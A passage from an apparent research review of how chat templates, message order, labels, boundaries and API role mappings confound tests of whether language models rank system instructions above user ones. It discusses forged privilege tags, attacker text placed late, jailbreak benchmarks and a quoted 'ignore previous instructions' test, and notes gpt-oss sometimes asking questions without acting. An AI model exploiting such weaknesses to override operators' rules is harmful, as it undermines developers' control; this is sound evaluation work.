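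Mathematics gave the opposite pattern. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues, 2026) compared accuracy with and without the chat template on 200 questions for each of six models, and the template lowered accuracy on all six. The paper also examined an earlier study's report that choosing which layers of a model to skip or repeat improves accuracy. It found that, in the earlier study's setup, the gain from the learned layer selector came only from repairing the format of the answers. A template might likewise change how a model presents an answer more than whether it finds one. In a conflict test, such a change would move replies into or out of the group that satisfies neither instruction, which would change the hierarchy score even if the model's priorities stayed the same.

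### An experiment that would measure the effect

Balp-Straffon and colleagues' benchmark already has the necessary parts. It combines 41 conflicts with 50 tasks and runs each conflict in both directions, giving 4,100 prompts per condition in plain wording. Short programs grade the replies. The conditions are a constraint in the system message alone, one in the user message alone, the conflict, and the same-channel control.

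A tester would run all four conditions in six formats:

1. the native template
2. the native template without end-of-turn markers
3. the native template without role names
4. another family's template
5. an exact imitation whose markers the tokenizer treats as ordinary text
6. no template

This takes 98,400 prompts per model, fewer than the original study's 114,800. The default prompts, dates and instructions should be the same in every format, so only the markers differ.

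Let S be the rate of following the system instruction in the conflict and C the rate for the same instruction in the control. The effect of format f on the role signal is then

L = (S_f − C_f) − (S_native − C_native).

With no template, S and C come from identical text, so L equals minus the native delta. This value represents a complete loss of the role signal, and the other formats should mostly fall between it and zero. If another family's template gives an L near zero, the role names probably produce most of the native delta. If L is close to the no-template value even for the imitation, the special tokens probably produce most of it.

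The two single-constraint conditions show whether a model still follows instructions in a foreign format. In the original study, all eight models followed a lone constraint at least 94% of the time. If that rate dropped to 70% in a foreign format, a fall in S could just mean that the model had become worse at following instructions. The test also needs models with a delta well away from zero. Gemma-4-31B, gpt-oss-20b and Llama-3.1-8B would be good choices, but Gemma-3-27B has almost no role signal to lose. Swapping the order of the two messages would show how much being closer to the start contributes, which *Position, Role or Label?* studies in 14 open-weight models.

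### Identical text or native templates

Researchers who compare many models disagree about whether to give each one its own chat template or give them all identical text. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, tested 30 open-weight models on quiz questions in six languages, and ran their main experiments without templates because some of the models had none. Omitting the templates suits their method, which compares the probabilities a model gives to four printed answers, so the model never has to take a turn in a conversation.

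Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) concluded in *LLM DNA* that raw text gives a fairer comparison between chat models and models without chat training. They compared the outputs of 305 models to find out which ones are related, for instance because one is a fine-tuned copy of another, and leaving out the chat templates improved accuracy by one to three points. This improvement is weak support for their conclusion, because by their description the test set had about 33 pairs of models, so a single pair was worth three points, and the results varied by about five points between random seeds.

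Those who prefer native templates reply that giving models identical text does not test them on equal terms. ChatML is Qwen's native format but not Llama's. Raw text is unfamiliar to every chat model, but the refusal figures show that removing the template weakens refusal far more in some models than in others. With native templates, Llama 3.2 carried out fewer harmful requests than Qwen2.5 (12.2% against 17.7%). With the request alone, it carried out more (35.7% against 32.1%). The second gap is small enough to be chance, but a comparison on raw text would still have missed the advantage Llama shows when the models are used as intended.

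Native templates don't isolate the model either. Llama 3.1's template adds two date lines and Qwen2.5's adds a sentence about its maker, so the score reflects both the weights and the template. But a developer who deploys the model also gets both, and a tester can remove much of the difference by supplying the same system message everywhere and fixing the dates. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) puts the same text under different roles to see when a model flags an error. It runs each open-weight model in its native template and treats the variety of role tokens as an advantage, because an effect that appears across model families can't be a quirk of one template.

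A study can also run both formats and see whether its conclusion holds. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) gave base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 the same plain prompt and measured how well their preferences matched a reference ordering. It then repeated the test with Qwen's chat template. The margins for two of the tuned models became much larger, but the tuned version stayed ahead of the base version at every size. The check did not estimate sampling error, and the ranking might not have held between models from different families.

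For conflict tests, the case for the native template is stronger than the case for raw text, because raw text removes the difference in role that the test is supposed to measure. Written labels such as "System:" would restore some of that difference, but the test would then measure how well a model respects labels in ordinary text. The practical reason to use raw text is that some models have no template, but those models have no trained roles to rank, so they don't belong in the comparison. A run in a foreign template is still useful as a second result if the tester reports it separately from the native score, because people do deploy models with the wrong template.

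## Separating the effect of the role from position and label

Even in a model's native template, a system message differs from a user message in more than its role. It comes first, the template gives it the system role, and it usually has a label, meaning words that present the text as a policy. An ordinary conflict test changes all three at once. If a model follows the system message in 80% of conflicts, the score doesn't show whether the model responded to the position, the role or the label.

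Three models could all score 80% for different reasons, and the reason matters to a developer who relies on the hierarchy for protection. A model that follows whatever comes first may drop a rule once other text comes before it. A model that follows labels may obey an email that begins "Operator policy". Only a model that follows the role gives priority to the text the developer put in the system message.

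Words that claim authority can influence a model more than the role does. Geng and colleagues found that models often ignored the system role but obeyed appeals to authority, expertise or consensus. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) followed this up by probing a model's activations. The probes detected conflicts between system and user more clearly than conflicts between such social cues. Yet the model consistently obeyed the stronger social cue, while it chose inconsistently between system and user.

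A model may also simply prefer one of the two instructions. Geng and colleagues measured this by putting both constraints in the user message, in both orders, and calculating

bias = (R₁ − R₂) / (R₁ + R₂),

where R₁ and R₂ are the rates at which the model follows each constraint. A bias of 0.5 means that it follows one constraint three times as often as the other, and many biases were larger than that. All six models preferred lowercase to capitals, for example. Running each conflict in both directions stops such preferences from raising or lowering the average. A model that always writes prose scores 100% when the system message asks for prose and 0% when it asks for JSON, which averages to 50%. The average is then no longer inflated, but a model that ignores the hierarchy completely still scores 50%.

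### Putting both instructions in one message

Balp-Straffon and colleagues compare each conflict with a same-channel control. Their 41 pairs of constraints cover language, formatting, word choice, tone, grammar and content. For the pair of JSON and plain prose, the four conditions look like this:

| Condition | System message | User message |
|---|---|---|
| System alone | JSON rule | Task |
| User alone | None | JSON rule and task |
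| Conflict | JSON rule | Prose rule and task |
| Same-channel control | None | JSON rule, prose rule and task |

The System Authority Delta is S − C, where S is the rate for the system instruction in the conflict and C is the rate for the same instruction when it comes first in the control. Both rates use plain wording, although the study also tried 25 combinations of wordings for the conflict.

Suppose a model follows the system instruction in 70 of 100 conflicts and 50 of 100 controls, which gives a delta of +0.20. A second model follows it in 70 of 100 cases under both conditions. It has the same hierarchy score but a delta of zero, so putting the instruction in the system message did not make this model more likely to follow it.

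| Model | System Authority Delta |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 |

Inability to follow the constraints can't explain this spread, because every model followed unopposed instructions at least 94% of the time. Since S must lie between 0 and 1, the deltas also imply that Gemma-4-31B followed the first instruction in at most 55% of its controls, and Llama-3.1-8B in at least 29%. Yet across all the wordings, Llama followed the system message in only 10% of conflicts.

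A model can notice a conflict without ranking its sources. Gemma-3-27B commented on the contradiction in 34.3% of its conflict replies, more than any other model, but its delta was close to zero. Gemma-4-31B commented on it in only 4.1%.

Another advantage of the delta over the raw rates is that it compares a model with itself under one pass threshold. Many of the study's checkers compute a continuous score, such as the share of capital letters, and convert it to pass or fail at a threshold chosen separately for each model and conflict. Two models can therefore face different standards on the same constraint, but an unusually strict or lenient threshold affects both terms of a model's delta.

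### The effect of a message boundary

The same-channel control changes the role, but it also puts both instructions in one message, whereas the conflict puts them in separate messages. *Position, Role or Label?* shows that splitting or combining the messages can by itself reverse which instruction a model follows.

The study's benchmark, WhoWins, has 1,080 scenarios, each with a task and up to five instructions that no single reply can satisfy together. In one scenario, the model writes the data that a web service returns, and each of the five instructions requires a different style of field name, such as camelCase or snake_case. Other scenarios involve which tool to call first, where to write a file, in what order to run three steps, or whether to refuse an action. Claude Opus 5 agents wrote the scenarios and were told to avoid any option that was obviously best on its merits. The researchers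 reviewed every batch.

The instructions come from five sources: the operator (the party that deploys the model), a repository's configuration, the user, a tool result, and a note saved from an earlier session. The study tested 14 open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families. It ran each Qwen model with thinking on and off, for a total of 26 model-modes, and used code to score all 1,887,356 replies.

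The Boundary experiment uses 270 scenarios in which the user's instruction conflicts with the saved note. Everything stays in the user role, and the task always comes last.

| Layout | Text the model receives |
|---|---|
| One message, instruction first | One user message with the user's instruction, the note and the task |
| One message, note first | One user message with the note, the user's instruction and the task |
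| Separate messages, instruction first | Three user messages: the user's instruction, the note, the task |
| Separate messages, note first | Three user messages: the note, the user's instruction, the task |

When the two conflicting lines were in one message, the models followed the first line in 72 to 95% of decided replies (those that follow exactly one of the two). When the lines were in separate messages, they followed the first in only 23 to 63%. The rate dropped by 20 to 61 points in every model-mode. For Qwen3.5-9B with thinking on, it fell from 86% to 25%, so splitting the lines across messages reversed which one the model usually followed, even though the wording and roles stayed the same.

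The separate layout also moves both lines out of the task's message and creates three user messages in a row, which is unusual in a chat. The boundary between the two lines may therefore not have caused the whole drop. Still, the models also preferred the first line when the operator's policy and the repository's configuration shared a system message, following the second line in only 11 to 36% of decided replies.

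This result changes how to read the System Authority Delta. Let T be the rate for an instruction that comes first in two separate user messages. Then

S − C = (S − T) + (T − C).

The first bracket is the effect of the role, and the second is the effect of splitting the message. In WhoWins, T − C was between −0.20 and −0.61. If the Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B respond similarly to message boundaries, the effect of splitting alone could produce their deltas of −0.15 to −0.29. Balp-Straffon and colleagues call these models anti-hierarchy, but the models may simply prefer the later message.

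The same reasoning suggests that positive deltas understate the role effect. Both studies tested gpt-oss-20b, which had a delta of +0.20 in one and a boundary effect of −0.20 in the other. Subtracting the boundary effect from the delta suggests a role effect of around +0.40. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different conflicts and counted replies differently. A fifth condition, with the two instructions in consecutive user messages, would measure T directly.

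### Position relative to the task

The position of the task also matters. Another WhoWins experiment, called the Ladder, sends the user's instruction, the tool result and the saved note in every order and moves the task among them. Qwen 3 followed the later of two lines in 69 to 89% of decided replies, Qwen 3.5 in 60 to 81% and gpt-oss in 51 to 58%. For Qwen 3, that share was 17 to 29 points lower when both lines came before the task. This may be because a line that comes after the task looks like a correction to it.

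Most system-user tests don't control for position. Geng and colleagues and Balp-Straffon and colleagues both put the user's constraint in the same message as the task, while the system's constraint usually stands alone in an earlier message. The user's constraint is therefore later and closer to the task, and either difference could make a Qwen model more likely to follow it.

The Ladder also tests each instruction without a conflicting one. Even then, the models followed a line from the user more often than the same line in a tool result, by up to 25 points. Part of the user's advantage over tools in conflicts may therefore come from models being less likely to act on tool text at all.

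### Sending the operator's line as user text

The Operator experiment isolates the effect of the role by putting the same line, with the same label (for example, "Operator policy for this deployment"), in either the real system message or a user message. The line comes before or after an opposing line from the user, a tool or the saved note, and the task follows both. Qwen 3.5 can't take a system message after the opposing line, and gpt-oss receives the system version of the line as a developer message.

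The table shows how often four of the model-modes followed the operator's line, as a percentage of decided replies.

| Model | Real role, first | Labelled user text, first | Real role, last | Labelled user text, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 9.9 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking on | 22.0 | 26.6 | 64.4 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, thinking on | 42.3 | 47.1 | Not available | 60.1 |
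| gpt-oss-120b | 74.9 | 67.9 | 87.6 | 54.2 |

Qwen3-8B scores lower when the line is in the system role, whether it comes first or last. For gpt-oss-120b, the developer role adds 7 points when the line comes first and 33 when it comes last, so the effect of the role depends on the position. Moving the line to the end raises gpt-oss-120b's score when the line is in a developer message but lowers it when the same text is in a user message.

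An ordinary test puts the system message first, where Qwen3-14B followed it 22% of the time, which would suggest a very weak hierarchy. When the system message came last, the model followed it 64% of the time. But the model followed the labelled user text almost as often when that came last, so most of the improvement comes from position.

The experiment never removes the label, so it can't measure the label's effect directly, but the Ladder allows a rough comparison. When two lines from the user, a tool or a note both came before the task, gpt-oss-120b followed the earlier one in about 52% of decided replies. It followed the operator's labelled text from the same position in 68%, so the operator label may add around 15 points on that model. On Qwen3-8B with thinking off, the gap is only about 5 points, well within sampling error.

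### Why the system role can lower the score

The effect of the real role varied widely by type of task, which can't be seen in the averages. When the operator's line came first and the task was to call a tool or write a file, all 26 model-modes followed the line less often in the real role than as labelled user text, by 6 to 49 points. Even gpt-oss lost 11 to 14 points. When the task was to format text, no model-mode showed a reliable loss, and gpt-oss gained 11 to 14 points from the real role.

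This may be because the system or developer turn also contains the tool definitions. A one-line policy in the real role sits next to that long block of structured text, and models may overlook it or treat it as part of the definitions. The labelled version comes later, in its own message.

Some of the results fit this explanation. The format tasks, which need no tools, showed no loss. On Qwen 3, a system message sent last gets its own turn, away from the tool definitions. Averaged over all task types, the real role lowered Qwen 3's scores by 5 to 38 points when the message came first. When it came last, the effect ranged from a loss of 17 points to a gain of 3.

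Tool definitions alone can't explain the loss, because tasks about the order of steps or about refusal also come with them, and gpt-oss gained 19 to 26 points from the real role on those tasks. Adding unused tools to the format tasks would be a simple test. If the loss appeared there too, the definitions would be the likely cause. Otherwise, the likely cause would be something about choosing a tool or a destination.

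Surrounding text can weaken a rule even when its role stays the same. In 50 tool and file-write scenarios, the study placed each instruction inside realistic text, such as an operator's prompt of about 200 words. The share of decided replies that followed the operator's line fell from 85% to 70% on gpt-oss-120b and from 76% to 46% on gpt-oss-20b. On Qwen models, the share rose in some cases and fell in others. A test with one-line system messages may therefore overstate how well gpt-oss follows a rule placed in the middle of a real prompt.

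These results give developers building agents a reason to test a rule in several places, but they don't justify moving every rule into the user's turn, because a model that gives more weight to late user text will also give more weight to late text from an attacker.

### Which replies count

Most of the WhoWins figures above leave out undecided replies. *Position, Role or Label?* also reports rates over all usable replies, meaning those not cut off by the length limit or affected by a technical fault. When the operator's line came first in the Ladder, gpt-oss-20b followed it in 62.94% of decided replies but only 34.57% of usable ones.

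About 55% of the usable replies were decided (34.57 / 62.94). The table gives the full breakdown, using the same calculation for other models. All columns except the last are percentages of usable replies.

| Model | Followed operator | Followed other source | Undecided | Operator's share of decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 51.0 | 16.4 | 32.6 | 75.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 34.6 | 20.4 | 45.1 | 62.9 |
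| Qwen3.5-27B, thinking off | 35.4 | 49.9 | 14.7 | 41.5 |

gpt-oss-20b is 21 points ahead of Qwen3.5-27B among decided replies, but the two are practically tied among usable replies. When gpt-oss-20b doesn't follow the operator, it usually follows neither source, whereas Qwen3.5-27B usually follows the other source.

In many of the undecided replies, gpt-oss asked for something instead of acting. In one trial, where the task was to clean up a set of records, the repository's configuration and the saved note gave different orders for the steps. The model said it couldn't retrieve a note from an earlier session and asked the user to provide the records. It then described the order it planned to use but never called a tool, so the reply counted for neither the configuration nor the note. Other replies were undecided because the checker couldn't classify their output.

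The right denominator depends on the purpose. A developer who needs the operator's rule carried out should look at usable replies, because a question back to the user doesn't complete the task. Decided replies are more useful to a researcher who wants to know which source a model prefers, but they can mislead when a setting also changes how often the model acts. On gpt-oss, with the operator's line first and all task types combined, the developer role added 1 to 4 points over labelled text among decided replies and 5 to 12 among usable ones. The role must therefore also have made decided replies more common, which the 1 to 4 point gain doesn't reflect.

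The denominator also affects comparisons between studies. Balp-Straffon and colleagues include every conflict reply, even refusals and replies that satisfy neither constraint. Geng and colleagues use the ratio R1 / (R1 + R2), which excludes those two kinds of reply.

### Priorities written in the text

A test can avoid roles by stating each instruction's rank in words. In a simple version of this from 2025, Geng and colleagues told models which of two constraints to follow, and in some runs labelled them "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2". With ordinary system-user separation, GPT-4o followed the higher-ranked constraint in 47% of replies. With a priority rule but no labels, it did so in 37% of replies when the rule was in the system message and 47% when it was in the user message. Adding labels raised these figures to 71% and 75%. Making clear which text the rule referred to had a much larger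 effect than changing the role that carried the rule.

Written ranks also allow more than two levels, which matters because results for pairs can't determine what happens when three instructions conflict. *Position, Role or Label?* gives an example with instructions A, B and C. Suppose one model has these orders of preference on different occasions:

- A, B, C with probability 0.5
- B, A, C with probability 0.2
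- C, B, A with probability 0.3

Another model uses the priority order A, B, C with probability 0.2, B, A, C with probability 0.5, and C, A, B with probability 0.3. In both models, A beats B half the time, and A and B each beat C 70% of the time, so the models would get identical scores on every pairwise test. But when all three instructions conflict, the first model most often follows A and the second most often follows B.

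*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from IHEval's, introduces a benchmark with up to 12 levels. Its design, ManyIH, wraps each instruction in a tag with a privilege number. Under a rule at the top, the model must follow as many instructions as possible and, where they conflict, follow the one with the lower number. All the conflicting instructions are in one message, and the researchers shuffle the numbers so that rank doesn't depend on position.

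The 853 tasks include 427 coding problems, each with 12 instructions about style, such as indentation and the type of quotation marks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of ten models, passed 42.7% of all the tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.5%, although OpenAI had reported scores above 99% for GPT-5 on some tests with two levels. All these models are from early 2026 or before, so the scores are dated.

A ManyIH score isn't comparable with an ordinary hierarchy score, because a reply passes only if it satisfies every instruction that should take precedence. Coding tasks have six such instructions, so a model that satisfied each one 94% of the time, independently, would satisfy all six only 69% of the time. GPT-5.4 satisfied every style instruction in 67.9% of the coding tasks, so its success rate on single instructions could have been quite high.

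The conflicts themselves still made the tasks harder. Zhang and colleagues kept the number of winning instructions constant and raised the number of levels from 6, with no conflicts, to 12, with up to 11 conflicts. Accuracy fell by 7 to 24 points, depending on the model.

ManyIH separates an instruction's rank from its position, role and content. The same instruction can have any rank in any place, and the design works even on models without a system role. The task is largely reasoning, because the model must read the rank numbers, apply the rule and keep track of the results. GPT-5.4's coding score rose from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% at high reasoning effort. ManyIH does not test the authority that a model learned to give the system role.

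The written tags also make the results sensitive to wording. Replacing ranks such as 1 and 2 with values such as 95 and 82, where the higher value wins, lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by about 8 points each on the coding tasks. Shifting the values by at most three, without changing their order, changed the pass or fail result on 16.4% of GPT-5.4's coding tasks. Some of those changes may be ordinary variation between runs, which rerunning the unchanged prompts would reveal.

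WhoWins includes a smaller test of this kind, in which two user messages each give an instruction and the system message says that the lower number wins. Models followed this rule in 51 to 99% of decided replies. Thinking helped most of the Qwen models. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B went from 76% to 95% with thinking on, though the two modes also used different sampling settings. The denominator matters here too, since gpt-oss-20b followed the rule in 92% of decided replies but only 48% of usable ones. No model reached 95% compliance across usable replies, even with just two levels.

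Anyone who can put text in the prompt can type a high-privilege tag, a security weakness that roles are meant to avoid. Zhang and colleagues warn of this risk. Their benchmark assumes that a trusted party assigns every tag, so a high score doesn't show that a model would reject a forged one.

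## How APIs and serving software map system and developer roles

WhoWins used self-hosted models, so its researchers could check every request against the model's chat template. A tester who calls a provider's hosted model sends a list of messages and sees only the reply. Before the messages reach the model, the provider's role mapping can rename a role, merge two messages, drop one or return an error, and only the error is easy to notice.

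### One operator rule on three companies' interfaces

In the earlier JSON item, the operator wants a JSON object and the user wants plain prose. The table shows how three companies' current interfaces handle the operator's rule. Its sources are OpenAI's text-generation and prompting guides; Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes*; and Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API*, Google's Interactions API reference, and Google's *OpenAI compatibility*, which describes an endpoint for programs written for OpenAI's format.

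| Interface | Page as of | Where the operator's rule goes | Operator messages later in the conversation | Handling of roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Responses | 21 November 2026 | `instructions` field, or first developer message in `input` | No placement rule in the guide | Guide lists developer, user and assistant |
| OpenAI Chat Completions | 19 November 2026 | First developer message in `messages` | No placement rule in the guide | Same three roles |
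| Anthropic Messages | 26 November 2026 | Top-level `system` field | System message allowed after a user turn, if it ends the list or an assistant turn follows | Error for a misplaced system message |
| Google generateContent | 25 October 2026 | `systemInstruction` field | None; the conversation takes only user and model messages | Google ignores a role name inside `systemInstruction` |
| Google Interactions (beta) | 26 August 2026 | `system_instruction` field | Each new interaction has its own field | The field is plain text without a role name |
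| Google's OpenAI-compatible endpoint | 1 November 2026 | System message in `messages` | No placement rule on the page | Examples use system and user |

Only OpenAI's guides use a developer role. Google Cloud's *Using OpenAI libraries with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, from June 2026, lists system, user, assistant, tool and function messages for a similar endpoint, but not developer messages. A script that follows each company's advice therefore tests developer against user messages at OpenAI, and system against user messages at Anthropic and Google. This comparison is useful to a customer who wants to know how well each model follows the customer's own rules, but it is a poor basis for judging which model ranks system messages more firmly, because OpenAI's hierarchy has another level above developer messages.

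OpenAI's two places for the rule also behave differently in longer conversations. The `instructions` field applies to a single turn, so if the caller continues the conversation by passing the previous response's ID, the first developer message carries over but the old `instructions` do not. If a test sets the JSON rule in `instructions` only on the first turn and asks for prose on the second, the rule no longer applies, and the checker would wrongly record a failure when the model writes prose.

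It is unclear whether `instructions` or a developer message ranks higher. A user in the forum thread *How to Effectively Use the "developer" Role in OpenAI Responses API?* guessed that `instructions` count as a system message, which OpenAI's Model Spec ranks above developer messages. In another thread, *Response Endpoint*, a user ran a few informal tests in which a developer message overrode `instructions`. The position of the two texts might explain that result, and a few tests aren't enough to settle the question.

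Anthropic's placement rule limits which experiments a tester can reproduce. In one layout of the WhoWins Operator experiment, the opposing line comes first, then the operator's system message, then the task in a user message. On Anthropic's Claude models, this request returns an error because a user message follows the system message. The tester could move the task in front of the system message, but that can itself change which instruction a model follows.

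According to the same page, Anthropic trains Claude to resist instructions that seem to work against the user, even in a system message, so in conflict items for Claude, wording such as "ignore what the user said" works less well than a statement of what has changed. The page also warns that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 may treat a system message that comes directly after a tool result as untrusted text and ignore it, because Anthropic trained them to resist attacks through tool results. If these models score low on a rule in that position, the cause may be this defence rather than a weak ranking of system over user.

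These rules change quickly. In September 2025, Anthropic's reference stated that input messages had no system role. By June 2026, Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages* listed one model that accepted system messages, Claude Opus 4.8, and forbade two in a row. In November it listed eleven models, and the interface accepted consecutive system messages and treated them as one section. A script that sends two contradictory system messages in a row would have stopped with an error in June but produced a score in November, for a conflict inside one section.

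Support for mid-conversation system messages also depends on the service used to access the model. The June page excluded Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, but by 25 June AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages* described the feature on Bedrock.

### When "system" and "developer" become the same role

OpenAI introduced developer messages with its o-series of reasoning models. In the forum thread *How is Developer Message Better than System Prompt*, a reply on OpenAI's behalf explains that the API would convert system messages to developer messages for o1, and developer messages to system messages for GPT-4o. Later in the thread, someone reports that the API had rejected a system message. According to *Three flavors of System Messages is a bit too much*, a thread from early 2025, the API translated either role except on o1-preview and o1-mini, which supported neither. These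 models are old, but the accounts show that the API could rename a script's message role on one OpenAI model and reject it on another.

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. In *Clarification on Chat Completion Roles, Capabilities, and Exposing Chain-of-Thought for o4-mini*, Microsoft moderator Jaya Shankar G S (2025) explained that Azure treats a system message to o1, o3, o3-mini or o4-mini as a developer message, and that callers should not send both in one request. A Microsoft code sample, in a copy from May 2026, still describes the developer message as equivalent to the system message for reasoning models. An outside tester can't measure whether a model on such a service ranks system above developer, because the service treats both as the same role.

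The conversion is visible in the open-weight gpt-oss models, where a caller's system message normally becomes a developer message because harmony keeps the system message for settings. According to *Position, Role or Label?*, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages. If another server copied the caller's text into the real system message, the JSON rule would rank one level higher and appear beside the settings instead of under its own heading. Two hosts could therefore both report "system against user" for gpt-oss when one had tested developer against user.

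Merging roles is worse than renaming them. Suppose a server accepts a system rule and a contradictory developer rule, then writes both into one developer message. In WhoWins, when two lines shared a system or developer message, 64 to 89% of decided replies followed the first line. A tester who didn't know about the merge could read such a figure as evidence that the model ranks system above developer, although line order could account for most of it.

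### Serving software and gateways

People who run open models usually want existing programs to work with them, so the serving software imitates OpenAI's or Anthropic's interface. The imitation can fall behind when the original changes. In June 2026, newer versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, began to send system messages in the middle of the message list. Syraxius reports in *Normalize Claude Code system messages*, a proposed fix, that the Anthropic-style endpoint of the serving program vLLM accepted only the user and assistant roles in that list and returned an error.

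A second proposal, from Yanakiev, extracted the system message and converted it before the request was validated. A reviewer suggested allowing the system role in the message list instead, so the existing code could pass the message on as an ordinary system message. Both approaches remove the error, but they may give the model different prompts. Moving the message to a field at the top would put a rule from late in the conversation at the start. Leaving it in place would preserve the order, but Qwen 3.5's template would reject it for not coming first.

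Gateways, which give callers one format for many providers, add another conversion. Bifrost, for example, turns the `instructions` field of an OpenAI-style request into Gemini's system instruction, as a single block of text. This is harmless for the JSON item because the rule still outranks the user's message. But when two operator-level texts conflict, it matters whether the gateway also puts developer messages into that block.

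Other common programs can change a conflict test in different ways:

- LiteLLM, the gateway behind most of the IH-Benchmark results, has an option for models without a system role. It turns the system message into user text and can merge it with the next message, which converts the conflict into its own same-channel control.
- Ollama, which runs models on a personal computer, lets a packaged model include a default system prompt, which can spoil a control just as a template's default does.
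- OpenRouter can send requests for one model name to several hosting companies. Unless the tester fixes the host, a single score may mix several role mappings and chat templates.

### How much the pair of roles changes a score

The best evidence comes from OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), which announced the IH-Challenge training data. OpenAI trained GPT-5 Mini on this data to produce the internal model GPT-5 Mini-R, then tested both models with the higher-ranked instruction in different roles. TutorJailbreak tests whether users can make a tutoring bot give away answers. Each cell gives the scores before and after training.

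| Test | System against user | Developer against user |
|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | 0.99, then 0.99 | 0.98, then 1.00 |
| TensorTrust | 0.86, then 0.94 | 0.76, then 0.91 |
| TutorJailbreak | 0.96, then 0.99 | 0.97, then 0.99 |
| OpenAI's internal conflict tests | 0.84, then 0.95 | 0.83, then 0.95 |

On three of the four tests, replacing the system role with the developer role changes the score by about a point at most. On TensorTrust, it lowers the original model's score by 10 points and the trained model's by 3. The error from an unnoticed conversion therefore depends on both the model and the test.

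The error can also distort a comparison between models. If a laboratory tested the original model through a service that delivers its rule as a developer message, and the trained model through one that delivers it as a system message, it would compare 0.76 with 0.94 on TensorTrust and report a gain of 18 points from training. With the role held fixed, the gain was 8 points for system messages and 15 for developer messages.

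OpenAI's internal tests also include conflicts between system and developer messages. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.86 on these both before and after training, while its scores on the other two pairs of roles rose by 11 and 12 points. Training that makes a model more resistant to users doesn't necessarily make it better at ranking the two levels above them. The conflicts may differ between these tests, so the scores don't show that one pair of roles is inherently harder. But the average over the three pairs rises from 0.84 to 0.92, and reporting only that average would hide that one pair didn't improve.

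A developer's blog post, *I tested if system prompts actually matter, here's what I found* (2026), illustrates how hard it is to compare providers. The user first demanded uppercase, and a later system message said to ignore previous instructions and write "HELLO!" in lowercase. GPT-5.4 answered in lowercase, but it answered in uppercase when the roles were swapped. Swapping the roles made no difference with GPT-5.4-mini. Claude Opus 5 answered the original version in uppercase.

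The post describes a single prompt, so each result may be one sample from a model that sometimes does the opposite. The test may also have differed between providers. OpenAI's API might have delivered the system message as a developer message, and the message to Claude used wording of a kind Anthropic describes as less effective. The post concludes that the result depends on how a company trained its model. That may be true, but the role mapping and the wording could produce the same pattern.

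A better experiment would send several hundred instruction conflicts to the same open-weight model through two hosts and compare both with a local run whose rendered prompt the tester has checked. No such comparison seems to have been published for instruction hierarchies. IH-Benchmark used several routes, but mostly for different models, so its scores can't separate the effect of the route from that of the model.

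### Text that providers add, merge or remove

Hosted models may receive text that the caller never sent. *API Models*, an unofficial collection of leaked prompts, reproduces a system message that OpenAI reportedly added to every API request for o3 and o4-mini, though OpenAI has not confirmed the text. The message opens with an identity line and a knowledge cutoff, much like the gpt-oss system message. It then tells the model to avoid Markdown, LaTeX, tables and horizontal lines unless the caller explicitly asks for them, but permits bullet lists.

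If the leak is accurate, a hidden instruction reinforces one side in some common conflicts. When the developer and user disagree over whether to use plain text or a table, it reinforces the request for plain text, whichever of them makes it. Testing each conflict with the roles swapped as well balances this effect in the average, as it does for a model's own preferences, but the hidden text could still make the model follow either source less consistently. Conflicts about language or length would be less affected.

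Providers can also change the boundaries between messages. According to Anthropic's reference in June 2025, the API combined consecutive user turns into one. Through such an API, the joined and separate layouts of the WhoWins Boundary experiment could reach the model in nearly the same form. The difference between their results would shrink towards zero, and the tester might wrongly conclude that message boundaries had no effect on the model.

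Anthropic has a beta option that deliberately removes a system message from the model's input once a later user message arrives, although the message remains in the list the caller sends. This is useful for reminders in an agent's loop. In a conflict test with several turns, however, a saved copy of the request would still contain a rule that the model no longer received.

Converting a request between API formats can change other settings as well as roles. For example, Google's OpenAI-compatible endpoint changes "minimal" reasoning effort to "low" for Gemini 4 Argon. A tester who sends the same value to two providers may therefore be comparing different amounts of reasoning as well as different roles.

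### How to detect a silent conversion

A tester running an open-weights model can log the rendered prompt on the server and read the role markers. If requests go through a gateway, the tester can log what the gateway sends and compare it with a direct request to the provider. Testers can't see the final prompt of a hosted model, so they have to rely on token counts and replies.

Most interfaces report how many input tokens they processed. OpenAI's documentation includes a function that predicts this number for an old version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each message costs four tokens of formatting and one for the role name, in addition to its content, and two more tokens open the reply. For k messages whose contents total T tokens, the expected count is

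N = 2 + 5k + T.

Suppose the two messages of the JSON item contain 19 tokens of content, so N = 2 + 10 + 19 = 31. A reported count of 75 would suggest that the server added 44 tokens of text. A count of 26 would suggest that it merged the two messages, removing one set of formatting tokens. The constants differ for other models, and the tester can estimate them by sending short conversations with one, three and five alternating messages.

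The method can't detect that system was renamed to developer if both names are one token long, because the count stays the same. It can also miss hidden text that a provider adds but leaves out of the reported total, so a count that matches the prediction doesn't prove that nothing was added.

A tester can check whether a message reaches the model by putting a harmless fact in it, such as a made-up booking code, and then using the user message to ask for the code. If the model repeatedly gives the right code, it must have received the text, but this doesn't show which role the text had. Asking the model about the role gives only weak evidence, because it can guess from the content.

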